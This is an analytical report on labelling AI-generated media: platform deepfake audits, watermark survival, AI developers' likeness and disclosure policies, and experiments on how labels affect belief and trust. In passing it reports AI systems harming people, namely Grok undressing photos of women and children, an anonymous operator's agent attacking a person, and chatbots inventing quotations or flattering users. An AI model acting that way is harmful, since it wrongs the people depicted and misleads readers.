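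The researchers identified 75 deepfakes. Of the 43 found through searches on the risky subjects, only 14 (33%) carried one of the platform's AI labels. The deepfakes with available view counts had a median of 160,000 views. They included fabricated war footage, fakes hidden inside longer compilations and many AI depictions of politicians. Labels were much more common on posts found through AI keywords, perhaps because people who tag a video "madewithai" aren't trying to hide that they used AI.

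A few weeks later, four of the deepfakes had disappeared, three from TikTok and one from Instagram. Two of those four had carried labels. X had restricted four sexual deepfakes to adults.

The 33% figure rests on 43 posts, which is too few to rank the platforms. The researchers also warn that the keywords, the new accounts and the time of collection all shaped the sample, so it does not show how much content is labelled across a whole platform. They could not see what the platforms had already removed, and they do not claim to have measured legal compliance. The posts were also hard to judge, and in the main round two annotators agreed on whether a post was a deepfake about 84% of the time before they discussed it. They counted content as AI-made only when they saw clear signs, so they probably missed the best fakes. Five posts that they had judged genuine or unclear had AI labels from the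 platform.

The study is also limited for someone in Brockett's position because its annotators judged images and used sound only as supporting evidence, so they could have missed cloned voices over ordinary pictures. They counted invented people and events as well as real ones, as EU law does, and gave no separate figure for fakes of real people.

### Marks that do not survive the upload

The second test was simpler because the researchers knew that every file was AI-generated. On 21 September 2026 they used each of ten popular AI tools to make a photorealistic picture and video of a person walking down the street, where the tool allowed both. They posted all 17 files to each platform except YouTube, where they posted only the eight videos. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%.

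Indicator, a publication about online deception, had run a similar test in March with more than 200 images and videos from Google, Meta and OpenAI.

| Platform | Labelled in Indicator's test, March 2026 | Labelled by Rijsbosch and colleagues' count, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Instagram | 15 of 105 | 14 of 17 |
| TikTok | About a third | 10 of 17 |
| YouTube | About half | 5 of 8 |
| X | Not tested | 7 of 17 |
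| LinkedIn and Pinterest | 67% each | Not tested |

Instagram's labelling has probably improved. The tests used different files, but in September Instagram labelled all five files from the three companies in Indicator's test. But five files from one account are thin evidence, and Indicator found that the result could depend on the upload device.

Progress elsewhere was uneven. The IPTC, which sets technical standards for news media, noted that YouTube had labelled everything from OpenAI's models in March. In September, YouTube did not label the one OpenAI video it received, although the file carried C2PA metadata, and TikTok labelled neither of its two OpenAI files. Only files from Google's Gemini were labelled on every platform. Every platform that Indicator tested except Instagram had done better in March than in Indicator's first audit in October 2025, which found labels on 169 of 516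 posts.

These failures are hard to excuse, because 15 of the 17 files in September carried marks that free tools could read. The other two, both from the company Luma, had only a visible watermark, yet Instagram labelled the picture and YouTube labelled the video. YouTube's label may have come from the internal detection system it introduced in May 2026. YouTube lets creators remove labels that this system applies, but not labels based on more reliable signals, which is a sensible way to handle false alarms.

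Rijsbosch and colleagues then downloaded their own posts and checked the marks again. Most of the metadata was gone, but the marks that Google's and OpenAI's verification tools detect had survived. TikTok consistently added new metadata to record its own label, and YouTube did so for some posts. So if somebody saves a labelled fake of Brockett from X and posts it to another platform, that platform may find no metadata identifying it as AI-generated. That is a good reason for the EU's Code of Practice to call for a watermark as well as metadata.

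Outsiders cannot check these results against the platforms' own figures. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to record their moderation decisions in a public database, but the database has no filter for labels. Of the four platforms, only Instagram has entries that allow a meaningful breakdown. Instagram had removed or demoted 99.97% of the content it tagged there as synthetic media, which suggests that posts that were only labeled rarely appear in the database.

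### What AI developers forbid

Unlike platforms, which receive files that already exist, AI developers can refuse to make them. Developers' usage policies tell customers what they may do, and the companies enforce them by warning customers or closing accounts. Documents such as OpenAI's Model Spec and Anthropic's constitution describe how the model should behave, and the companies use them in training.

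Two of the largest AI developers have impersonation rules that mainly protect the audience. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban impersonation, deceit and defamation. They also ban using someone's likeness, including a photorealistic image or voice, without consent "in ways that could confuse authenticity". The December 2024 version of Google's Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy bans impersonating a living or dead person "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive".

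A clear spoken notice might bring the bookshop chain's advert within the wording of both policies, but the advert could still infringe Brockett's right of publicity. OpenAI reminds customers that its rules don't replace the law, but a customer who reads only the policy could easily conclude that a label is enough.

OpenAI used to apply a stricter rule. In January 2024 it suspended the developer of Dean.Bot, a chatbot that imitated the US presidential candidate Dean Phillips on behalf of a political group that supported him. OpenAI did so even though a notice told users they were talking to AI, because its rules at the time forbade political campaigning and impersonating someone without consent.

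xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, refers more directly to the person's rights. Its acceptable use policy of January 2025 forbids violating a person's privacy or right of publicity and depicting people pornographically. For a long time the product did not match the policy. In August 2025 a reporter for The Verge found that a "spicy" setting in Grok's video generator produced topless footage of Taylor Swift, although she had not asked for nudity. Around New Year, users on X had Grok alter photographs of women and children to undress them. X first restricted the image feature to paying subscribers, then announced in mid-January 2026 that Grok would stop editing real people into revealing clothes. The European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act that month. Many of the images appeared in public replies from Grok's own account, so their origin was obvious, and that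 did nothing for the people in them.

Voice cloning has a similar gap between what the terms require and what companies check. In March 2025 the American organisation Consumer Reports tested six cloning products. Four of them, including those of ElevenLabs and Lovo, would copy a voice from a public recording if the user only ticked a box confirming the right to do so. Descript and Resemble AI made this harder. The products may have changed since, but the test shows that a consent rule does little to prevent unauthorised cloning when the only check is the user's word.

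### Invented quotations and published text

OpenAI's usage policies do not mention quotations. A customer who deliberately fabricated a statement by Brockett would probably break the rules on deceit, impersonation or defamation. The journalist in the library story would not obviously break any of them, because he believed that she had said the sentence.

Rules for the model's behaviour cover honest mistakes. In the October 2025 version of the Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gave inaccurate and potentially damaging information about a person as an example of an execution error, which a model makes despite understanding the task. It listed remedies including avoiding factual errors and expressing uncertainty. On 29 October 2026, OpenAI revised the document around five values, one of them honesty and transparency. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarised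 this value as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. A model that followed it would tell the user if it had composed a sentence that it put in quotation marks.

The Model Spec also ranks its rules by who can change them. Users and developers cannot override root-level rules. A user can override a user-level rule with an explicit instruction, and even hints in the context can override a guideline. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the ranking mostly unchanged, though OpenAI's description of root-level rules now puts more emphasis on preventing violations of the law and the exposure of private personal information.

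That wording could protect a named person, since defamation and the unauthorised commercial use of a voice are unlawful in many places. But a model asked to write an advert in Brockett's voice cannot easily tell which country's law applies or whether she has signed a contract. This is a difficult case, and Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples in the Spec have obvious answers and so are little help with difficult cases.

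OpenAI also moved the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions from root level to user level. Sending an email is the kind of irreversible act OpenAI had in mind. Brockett can therefore tell her agent to answer invitations without checking with her. Mowshowitz was sad to see the change, but he reports an AI model's assessment that it makes no practical difference because users could already give such instructions. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* presents the whole revision as a move towards using judgment in situations that instructions do not cover.

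Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, sets a high standard of honesty for Claude's sincere assertions but does not count role play that a user has set up as lying. Under these rules, the fan who has a chatbot play Brockett is not being deceived. A business can give Claude another name and personality, but Claude must not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks. The constitution's standards for a good professional also include not deceiving third parties on behalf of the person one works for. An agent that followed this standard could decline the festival's invitation for Brockett but could not pretend to be her if the organisers asked.

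Anthropic has relaxed a disclosure rule for its customers. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic bans Claude-built fake sites aimed at gaming AI answers*, compared the usage policy that took effect on 12 November with the previous one. The old policy treated automatically generated content for publication as a high-risk use, which required human review and disclosure that AI was involved. The new one removes that use from the high-risk list. A magazine outside the EU that publishes Claude's articles unread may now have no duty to label them under either the policy or the law. Customers who use Claude for decisions on matters such as someone's health, job or credit must still have a qualified human review the output and tell the person affected that AI was involved.

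The new policy is stricter about deception itself. It bans fake reviews, fake accounts and networks of websites built to influence what search engines and AI systems report. That could help someone like Brockett if a rival planted false stories about her for chatbots to repeat. Anthropic can also now act when it suspects a violation, whereas the old text referred to learning of one. Rijo notes that Anthropic has added warnings and usage limits to its possible responses.

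### Living authors' styles

Several developers restrict the imitation of style more than the law requires. In March 2025 OpenAI announced that its image generator would refuse requests for pictures in the style of a living artist but still allow broader styles, such as a film studio's. In July 2026 it applied a similar rule to prose. *ChatGPT can no longer help rip off your favorite author* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that ChatGPT declined to imitate Stephen King's distinctive voice and instead offered an original piece built on "small-town dread". ChatGPT still imitated Shakespeare and Christopher Marlowe.

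Keverenge describes an audit by a group called No Latency, which found that other companies had chosen differently. Google's Gemini simply complied with requests that named an author. Claude and Microsoft's Copilot complied but added disclaimers or warnings. Perplexity refused such requests for both living and dead authors.

The writer who wants a ghost story in Brockett's manner would get a refusal, a story with a warning or a story without one, depending on the chatbot. The warning would appear in his chat window, and he could leave it out of the published book. A refusal protects Brockett more, but only if his request names her. Keverenge suggests that OpenAI made the change to avoid more legal trouble with authors already suing it, and that some users complained that the change had disrupted their work.

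### How OpenAI changed the defaults in Sora

OpenAI released Sora, an app for making and sharing AI videos, on 30 September 2025. Living people could appear in videos only if they opted in by recording a short video of themselves to prove their identity. They decided who else could put them in videos and could withdraw permission later. These rules did not protect dead people, because OpenAI allowed videos of historical figures without asking anyone for permission.

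Within days, users had filled the app with videos of dead celebrities. They made Martin Luther King Jr. say and do demeaning things, and put the comedians Robin Williams and George Carlin into new scenes. Williams's daughter Zelda publicly asked people to stop sending her AI videos of her father. In mid-October, OpenAI paused videos of King at his estate's request and said that representatives of other recently deceased public figures could ask it to block their likenesses. It cited free-speech interests in depicting historical figures, but accepted that families should ultimately have control.

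The opt-in rule for the living also failed at first. Users made videos of the actor Bryan Cranston, who had never agreed to appear, and he took the matter to SAG-AFTRA, the actors' union. MacRumors' *OpenAI Strengthens Sora Protections Following Celebrity Deepfake Concerns* (2025) reported that OpenAI issued a joint statement on 20 October with Cranston, the union and the main talent agencies. OpenAI expressed regret and kept the rule unchanged, but said that it had strengthened the safeguards that enforce it.

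OpenAI changed its default for videos of dead people from free use to use until somebody objects. That helped King's estate, which had lawyers and could get OpenAI's attention. A family without lawyers or a way to get OpenAI's attention would first have to find out that the videos existed. OpenAI also did not specify how long after death a person stops counting as recently deceased.

Sora's videos carried a visible watermark from the start, but the families still objected. Zelda Williams knew the videos were fake. She objected to people using her father as a puppet, which a watermark could not address. Websites offering to remove the watermark also appeared within about a week, so viewers could not rely on seeing it.

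Strict consent rules can also block satire. If the comedian had used Sora to make his video of Brockett, the app should have refused him, even though courts in many countries would probably protect the joke. Six months earlier, OpenAI had made the opposite choice for still pictures, letting people generate images of adult public figures unless those figures opted out. A realistic video with sound can deceive more people than a picture can, which may justify the difference, but a public figure had to know about both systems to be protected in both.

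By March 2026, OpenAI was describing its safeguards more fully. Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content* reported the company's statement that every Sora video included visible and invisible signals of its origin, as well as C2PA metadata. Within days, OpenAI announced that it would close the app, although developers could still use the underlying model for some months.

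Rijsbosch and colleagues used that developer route for their upload test in September. Their video, of a person walking down a street, had the metadata but no visible watermark. Instagram and X labelled it, but TikTok and YouTube did not, so viewers on those two platforms would have seen no sign that the person was not real.

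## What do labels do to audiences and to the people who use them?

Platforms labelled only a third of the deepfakes that researchers found through searches on risky subjects. A label helps only if people notice it, understand it and change their minds because of it. Experiments have also tested whether labels have the side effects of making unlabelled fakes more convincing and penalising people who are honest about using AI.

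### Noticing and understanding a label

*The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings* (Clark and Lewandowsky, 2026) reports three experiments with 175, 275 and 223 participants. In two of them, people watched a minute of apparently secret footage in which John Carter, an invented local official, admitted to taking a bribe. In the other, an invented vegan influencer confessed that someone had seen her eating meat. Before watching, some participants read a warning that the specific video they were about to see was a deepfake.

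Between 60% and 82% of the people who read that warning and then watched a deepfake believed it was one. Most of them said they could tell from the video itself, for example from visual defects, and at most 43% mentioned the warning. Deepfakes will have fewer visible defects as they improve, so viewers will have to rely more on labels, which many do not seem to trust.

Clark and Lewandowsky also tried a generic warning that only reminded people that deepfakes exist. It did not make people more likely to think the video was fake, but it lowered belief in Carter's guilt, even when the video was genuine. In *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings*, people were told that at least one of five videos of the actor Tom Cruise was a deepfake. Only 21.6% picked out the fake without also calling a genuine video fake. A general warning makes people doubtful without identifying what they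 should doubt, much like the disclaimer at the foot of a chatbot window.

A label's wording and design also affect how people respond to it. Epstein and colleagues (2023) found that people correctly connect "AI generated" with content made by AI, but take "deepfake" or "manipulated" to mean that somebody intends to mislead them. Gamage and colleagues (2025) tested ten label designs on 911 people, varying the tone, colours and icons, position and level of detail. *That's another doom I haven't thought about* (Höltervennhoff, Ricker and colleagues, 2025) reports that all ten designs led people to believe that AI had made or edited the content, but how far people trusted the label depended on its design. In *Examining the Impact of Label Detail and Content Stakes on User Perceptions* (2025), 105 people found more detailed labels more transparent but were no more or less willing to engage with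 the images.

These experiments mostly put labels where participants could hardly miss them, while some platforms put labels in a post's description. The experiments are therefore better evidence of how people understand labels than of whether they notice them.

### Belief and persuasion

The specific warning reduced the influence of the fake confession but did not remove it. In the experiment with 275 people, 87% of those who saw the deepfake without a warning thought Carter was guilty and cited the video as a reason, compared with 47% of those who saw the specific warning. In a comparison group, 10% did so after seeing a version in which slot machine noise drowned out the incriminating words. About half of the people who accepted that the video was fake still relied on it in judging guilt.

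One objection is that Carter is fictional, so some participants may have treated the confession as part of the story. Viewers of a crime drama likewise judge a character guilty while knowing that an actor plays him. Clark and Lewandowsky found no sign of this in the participants' written explanations but accept that they cannot rule it out.

Another weakness is that the researchers excluded anyone who could not answer a question about something said near the end of the bribery video. This would have removed people who stopped listening because of the warning, which could make the warning look weaker than it was.

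*Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings* (Spearing, Norgard and colleagues, 2026) avoided that problem by excluding no participants. In each of two experiments, 1,250 people in the UK read about an invented hit-and-run accident. Most then watched a deepfake podcast clip in which a witness accused a local politician, Christian Whittaker, of being the driver. Some first read a warning that the clip was a suspected deepfake and that its content was likely to be false. The warning accounted for roughly 13% of the variation in guilt ratings in one experiment and 6% in the other. But people who read the warning still thought Whittaker more likely to be guilty than people who never saw the clip did.

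Spearing and colleagues also told some participants that the witness was a publicity seeker with fraud convictions. Even combined with the warning, this removed only about half of the clip's effect. The researchers suggest that people warned to distrust the accusation still don't know who was driving, so they fall back on the only suspect they have. In the study, the warning appeared alone on the screen for at least five seconds, so an ordinary platform label would probably have less effect.

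Labels seem to help people remember which videos were fake. In *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), 204 people watched genuine and deepfake statements by Joe Biden, each labeled as genuine or fake. They later correctly identified 94% of the deepfakes and 84% of the genuine videos. People who disliked Biden did better, perhaps because they examined his statements more critically. However, the experiments on Carter suggest that remembering a video was fake is easier than ignoring what happened in it.

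*Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* describes an experiment in which 1,601 Americans read an AI-written message about a public policy, such as letting colleges pay student athletes. The researchers told some participants that AI had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had, and told the rest nothing about who wrote it. Hedrih (2026) reported in *Slapping an “AI-generated” label on political messages* that the messages shifted people's views by almost 10 percentage points and that the labels made no significant difference, although most participants believed them.

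The difference between the confession and the policy message makes sense, because a confession on video is evidence only if the person really made it, while a good argument for paying student athletes is equally good whoever wrote it. If somebody published an AI-written essay against library closures under Hanne Brockett's name, a label might not stop it from persuading readers, but it might stop them from believing she wrote it. The experiment with policy messages did not test that second effect.

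People can also doubt a text without changing their opinion of its subject. In *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content*, a representative sample of 3,861 people in the UK read a news article about a proposed policy. Those who saw an AI label rated the article as less accurate and were less interested in the policy, but were no less likely to support it.

Nearly all these results depend on what people say after seeing the content. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* (2026) points out that researchers cannot tell from such answers whether a label changes what people perceive or what they are willing to say. Someone who has just read "AI-generated" may express doubt because that seems to be the expected answer.

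### Process labels and harm labels

In 2024 Wittenberg, Epstein, Berinsky and Rand distinguished two aims a label can have. A process label describes how content was made, for example "AI-generated". A harm label warns that the content may mislead. A provider can automatically attach a process label to everything its system makes, but somebody has to judge the content before attaching a harm label.

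The same four researchers and a fifth later tested both kinds of label in *Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025). Each of 7,579 Americans saw one real social media post with an AI-made image that journalists or fact-checkers had already called misleading. The post appeared with or without a label, and participants later rated how far they believed its claims. The effects below are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers vary, and 0.2 usually counts as a small effect.

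| Label | Kind | Fall in belief, compared with no label |
|---|---|---|
| "AI-Generated" (first experiment, 3,223 people) | Process | 0.14 |
| "Manipulated" (first experiment) | Closer to harm | 0.27 |
| "False" (first experiment) | Harm | 0.23 |
| "Generated using artificial intelligence" and "could mislead people" (second experiment, 4,356 people) | Both | 0.34 |

Every label reduced belief, and the one that combined both messages reduced it by a useful amount. The difference between "False" and "AI-Generated" was too small to be statistically reliable, while the difference between "Manipulated" and "AI-Generated" was somewhat clearer. Labels that mentioned only AI had little effect on whether people said they would share or like a post. This makes them weaker at stopping fakes from spreading, but better suited to informing people without discouraging harmless uses of AI.

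Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan, in *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, found almost no difference between the two kinds of label among 877 German Instagram users. Belief that the event in an AI image had happened fell by 0.27 standard deviations with the label "AI-generated" and by 0.28 with "Misleading". The researchers suggest that people treat any label as a general cue to be careful. But the small print under "Misleading" also included a note that AI had generated the media, so the experiment compared a process label with a combined one.

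A harm label may not work when the risk comes from a conversation rather than a false image. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), 2,610 people talked to a chatbot that tended to agree with them. Some saw a banner identifying it as AI, and others saw one that also warned it might validate them even when they were wrong. The labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how much it influenced them.

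### What happens to unlabelled content

People who get used to seeing labels on AI images may take a missing label as a sign that an image is real. Pennycook and colleagues found a similar "implied truth effect" in 2020 with fact-checks on news headlines. Warnings on some false headlines reduced belief in those headlines but slightly increased belief in the headlines without warnings. The increase was about a third the size of the reduction.

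Pawelczyk and colleagues tested whether AI labels do the same. Each participant saw 12 Instagram-style posts, six with AI-made or AI-altered images and six with genuine news photographs. In the groups that saw labels, three of the AI images carried one. Participants rated whether each event had taken place, and the researchers converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1. A label lowered an image's rating by about 0.09. Seeing labels on other images raised the ratings of unlabelled images by about 0.02.

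That increase came mainly from genuine photographs, which is a benefit. For unlabelled AI images, the increase was 0.011 and not statistically significant, though the study was too small to establish whether the increase differs between the two kinds of image. The evidence that labels make unlabelled fakes more credible is therefore weak.

Suppose the effect on unlabelled images is real and just as large for unlabelled fakes. If platforms label a share *c* of all fakes, the average change in belief would be roughly −0.09*c* + 0.02(1 − *c*). Labelling would then reduce belief in fakes overall once it covered more than about 18% of them. Platforms labelled a third of the risky deepfakes, which is above that threshold. This is only a rough guide because it assumes that labelled and unlabelled fakes do equal damage, and the people who make the most harmful fakes are the most likely to remove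 the marks that trigger labels.

The effect of labels may matter more for false claims that do not involve AI images. Höltervennhoff and colleagues surveyed 1,354 people about true and false claims paired with AI-generated or human-made images. Labels reduced belief in false claims that came with AI images, but made people more likely to believe false claims that came with human-made ones. For example, someone could post a genuine photograph of Brockett outside a courthouse and falsely state that she had just lost a plagiarism case. Some viewers might trust the caption more because the photograph had no AI label.

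Falsely calling a genuine video a deepfake can also discredit it, as Grohmann, Halle and Appel (2026) found. When Clark and Lewandowsky gave people this false warning about the genuine video of Carter, the share who relied on the video to judge him guilty fell from 90% to 66%. The same warning had a smaller and statistically non-significant effect on the genuine video of the influencer. A public figure caught on camera could benefit by calling the recording AI-made.

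### The cost to honest users

People who admit to using AI are trusted less. Schilke and Reimann (2025), in *The Transparency Dilemma*, tested this across tasks ranging from writing messages to making art, and across roles including supervisors and professors. The University of Arizona's *Disclosing AI use can backfire, research shows* reports 13 experiments with more than 5,000 participants, all of which found this loss of trust. Students trusted a professor about 16% less after learning that the professor had used AI for grading, and clients trusted a graphic designer about 20% less. Rewording the disclosure did not remove the loss of trust, and it made no difference whether disclosure was voluntary or compulsory. The loss was smaller among people who liked technology and thought AI was accurate.

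People lose more trust when their AI use is exposed than when they disclose it, but disclosing is not always better for their reputation. If disclosure loses an amount of trust *d* and exposure loses a larger amount *e*, someone who cares only about reputation does better by staying silent unless the chance of exposure is greater than *d*/*e*. If *e* is twice *d*, for example, silence is better whenever the chance of being caught is below half. Brockett would run little risk by not telling her translator that AI had drafted her letter, unless the text carried a watermark that the translator could check. When rules ask people to disclose but no one can check, the people who comply therefore bear most of the loss of trust. The University of Arizona's *Being honest about using AI at work makes people trust you less* notes that the penalty may fade as AI becomes more common.

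Labels can also make people doubt content that is true. In Höltervennhoff and colleagues' survey, people were more hesitant to believe true claims when the AI image beside them was labelled. In 2024, Altay and Gilardi found in experiments with 4,976 people in the US and UK that labelling a headline as AI-generated made it seem less accurate, even if it was true or a human had written it. Participants assumed that AI had written the article without human help. Lin and Zhang tested science texts on 433 people and found that an AI label made correct information less credible and false information more credible. It isn't obvious why false information gained credibility, and a single experiment can't show that this happens generally. But an accurate, carefully checked biography of Brockett could lose readers' trust because of a label that didn't mention the checking.

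The evidence on whether labels reduce likes and shares is mixed. Labelling made no difference to engagement in Gamage and colleagues' experiment, but Rijsbosch and colleagues cite two 2026 studies that found it could reduce engagement. Creators who expect a label to shrink their audience have a reason not to disclose.

### The person depicted

Several of these experiments featured real people, but they mostly measured whether viewers believed the content, not what they thought of the person afterwards.

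| Experiment | Who appeared or was accused | What participants judged |
|---|---|---|
| Wittenberg and colleagues | Real politicians, celebrities and religious leaders, among others | Whether the post's claims were true, and whether they would share it |
| Pawelczyk and colleagues | Real people, including the boxer Mike Tyson, whom an AI image falsely showed with a Palestinian flag | Whether the event had happened |
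| *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* | Joe Biden | Which statements were genuine |
| *Deepfake detection with and without content warnings* | Tom Cruise | Which video was fake |
| Clark and Lewandowsky | An invented official and an invented influencer | Whether the person was guilty and, for the official, fit for public office |
| Spearing and colleagues | An invented politician, whom an invented witness accused | Whether the politician was guilty |

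The two studies that came closest to measuring harm to a reputation therefore used fictional people. In Clark and Lewandowsky's first experiment, participants who watched the deepfake after a specific warning rated Carter about one standard deviation less suitable for public office than participants who had not heard the confession, which is a large difference. The experiment had no group that saw the deepfake without a warning, so it cannot show how much of the damage the warning prevented.

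Viewers know far more about Tyson or Biden than about Carter. That knowledge might help them reject an implausible fake, so a warning might work better on fakes of famous people. A private person whose colleagues see a fake confession is more like Carter, because many viewers have nothing else to judge by.

*Radical Right-Wing Political Deepfakes Can Successfully Delegitimize Targeted Political Actors* (2026) reports three-round experiments in the US and the Netherlands in which deepfakes damaged politicians' reputations even when viewers suspected that the footage was fake. Suspicion is not the same as a label, but the finding suggests that labeling a video as AI-generated would not fully protect the person in it. A correction that addresses the accusation itself may do more. When journalists fact-checked fake scandal videos, the damage to an innocent politician's reputation shrank and in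 some cases disappeared. A fact-check can tell viewers what actually happened, while an AI label leaves the gap that Spearing and colleagues describe.

These experiments measured only how labels affect audiences, not whether a label reduced the depicted person's distress, kept them from losing work or income, or made it easier to get a fake taken down.

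## Which disclosures should an AI system enforce, and which should it leave to users?

Labels may do little for the person a fake depicts, but AI companies still have to decide what their products disclose. A system enforces a disclosure if the user cannot switch it off. It can also disclose by default and let the user change or remove the notice, or leave disclosure entirely to the user. Hanne Brockett's email agent could start every email with an AI notice, include one unless she deletes it, or add one only when she asks.

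### Enforce it, because the named person is absent

When a journalist asks a chatbot to help with an article on libraries, Brockett is not in the conversation and cannot object to the sentence attributed to her. The sentence then goes to the magazine, its readers and anyone who quotes it, and its origin gets harder to trace at each step. The system can most easily attach a record of that origin when it generates the sentence.

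Users may not disclose AI help if the choice is left to them. Fang, Wen and Lee (2026), in *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, asked 727 people in the US to imagine either reading or writing a text produced with AI help, and to say whether the writer needed to disclose that help. In the study's baseline case, where the writer gave the AI little direction, people who imagined being the writer had 79.7% lower odds of thinking disclosure was necessary than people who imagined being the reader. The published estimates imply that this gap almost closes when the writer steers the AI towards a planned text.

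In *Disclosure By Design*, Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues (2026) argue for building disclosure into the model itself. Four of the five work at the UK government's AI Security Institute, which tests AI systems. They point out that a label in a chat window disappears when a company connects the same model to a phone line, and that a fraudster can leave it out. At a minimum, they want a model to say that it is an AI whenever someone directly asks, whatever role it is playing.

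Their rule distinguishes what a chatbot is from the role it plays. A companion chatbot may answer yes to "Are you my girlfriend?" because that is its role, but it must answer no to "Are you a human?" A fan could therefore talk to an imitation Brockett all evening without interruption and still get an honest answer if they asked whether it was human.

A rule that an AI must identify itself when asked helps only people who think to ask. Parents who hear a clone of their child's voice begging for a ransom probably won't, as Gausen and colleagues acknowledge. The rule also doesn't protect Brockett, because a chatbot that admits to being an AI can still use her name.

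### Leave it to users, because they know the context

Brockett knows whether her translator would care that software drafted the letter, and a publisher knows whether a book is a novel or a memoir. The system usually lacks this information, and it is not accountable for the result. EU law already relies on this difference between users and systems when it requires deployers to label deepfakes and lets an editor take responsibility for a checked article instead of labelling it.

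Users can also write more useful disclosures than software can. *More Human or More AI?* (2026) recommends disclosures that specify how, when and where AI contributed. A system can add an "AI-generated" label automatically, but only Brockett can truthfully write that software drafted the letter from her notes and that she rewrote the ending.

The details that mattered to readers in Fang and colleagues' study are ones that users know best. Readers' odds of thinking disclosure necessary were about two and a half times as high when the writer had copied the AI's text almost unchanged, and roughly half as high when the writer could have produced something similar alone. Neither the writer's effort nor the purpose of the text made a significant difference. A chatbot has a record of what it wrote, but usually not of how much of that reached the final version.

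An enforced notice can also expose people. Someone who uses AI because of dyslexia would have to tell every correspondent something about how they write, and could lose those correspondents' trust.

This position depends on users being identifiable and informed. The operator of the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh was anonymous, so nobody could hold them responsible. The journalist in the library story is identifiable, but he can't take responsibility for something the system made up if he doesn't know it was made up.

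### Ask the named person first

Kirkpatrick's argument in *Deepfakes at Face Value* leads to a stricter rule, because it holds that a realistic fake can wrong someone even if it deceives and harms nobody. Kirkpatrick starts with ordinary examples. A trespasser who damages nothing still wrongs the owner, and someone who secretly breaks a promise not to photograph a person still wrongs that person. Following the philosopher David Owens, Kirkpatrick explains these cases by our interest in deciding what others may do to us or with what is ours, an interest we have even when we would suffer no harm.

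People act in public through their faces and voices. Faking either without permission is the primary wrong, and any damage to the person's reputation or peace of mind is a further one. A label can reduce only that damage. Posting photographs of yourself online does not give others permission to fake you.

On this view, permission settles the matter even if the deepfake later harms the person who agreed to it. Kirkpatrick also welcomes authorised uses, such as recreating the voices of people who have lost theirs to the nerve disease ALS.

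The right is narrower than a general veto. It does not stop someone from showing a hairdresser a stranger's photograph or drawing a caricature, which is an interpretation of its subject rather than a simulation.

The comedian's video of Brockett awarding herself a prize is a hard case for this distinction. On Kirkpatrick's view, the comedian may draw the scene by hand but may not generate it from Brockett's face without permission, even if the joke is the same and every viewer knows the video is fake. Kirkpatrick replies that the wrong never depended on confusing viewers. But then the objection rests largely on software having processed her face, and it is not obvious why that should matter so much. A human impressionist can make someone seem to say or sing something without processing any data, as the singer whom Ford's agency hired to imitate Bette Midler did.

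Hutiri and colleagues describe how a system could check permission. In their example, a user asks for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the singer Grimes. One AI agent identifies the song and the voice, and another looks them up in a registry of consent. Grimes allows people to use her voice with their own recordings but not with other people's songs. The song is not in the registry, which also counts as a refusal of consent. The system therefore refuses the request and suggests something Grimes permits. People can change or withdraw their consent, or grant it for a limited time.

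### Match the disclosure to the harm

The European Commission warns in its guidelines about "banner blindness", the habit of ignoring notices that appear too often. It expects one prominent notice to be enough for most conversations with AI, but wants reminders in riskier settings such as financial advice, health advice and companion chatbots. In the experiment on a chatbot that flattered its users (*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*), a plain AI banner did not significantly change any measure of what people thought of the chatbot; only banners that described the flattery did.

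A rough calculation illustrates this approach. Suppose that, without a notice, a share *p* of outputs of some kind would mislead people, each misleading output would cause harm *h*, and a notice would prevent a share *r* of that harm. If the notice does harm *c* per output, through annoyance, lost trust or spoiled jokes, it is worth adding when *p* × *r* × *h* is greater than *c*.

For a corrected comma, *p* is close to zero, so the notice is not worth adding. For a cloned voice that phones people to ask for money, *p* and *h* are both high. In the bookshop advert, a notice might inform listeners perfectly, but *r* is close to zero for Brockett's loss of control over her voice. The notice does not help her however large *h* is, so this approach favours refusing to make the clone.

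The harm is hard to estimate because often the only evidence is the user's request, and a fraudster who wants a cloned voice can say it is for a birthday message.

### Tests for a default

Each position identifies something that a good default should take into account, and together they suggest five tests.

**Does the system have the fact to be disclosed?** The system has a record of having generated a text and of any source it retrieved. An email agent also has a record of whose account it uses and whether that person opened a message before it was sent. The system usually has no record of whether the named person agreed to something. Guessing is risky because people believe wrong labels. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence That AI Disclosure Shapes Face Evaluation* reports that when pictures of faces were mislabeled, viewers had no reliable way to tell, and their responses fitted the label better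 than the face's real source.

People outside a conversation need a disclosure only if the output reaches them. Software can detect when an agent sends an email or a user exports a video, but not when somebody copies a sentence out of a chat window by hand. The Commission makes a related exception for live content in games and virtual reality, which can go unmarked if nobody records or shares it, marking is not technically feasible, and the people present know that it is AI-made.

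**Could a reader take it as genuine?** The Commission does not expect deployers to plan for strangers who share a deepfake beyond its foreseeable audience. A provider can be more cautious, since a hidden mark does not interfere with the viewer's experience.

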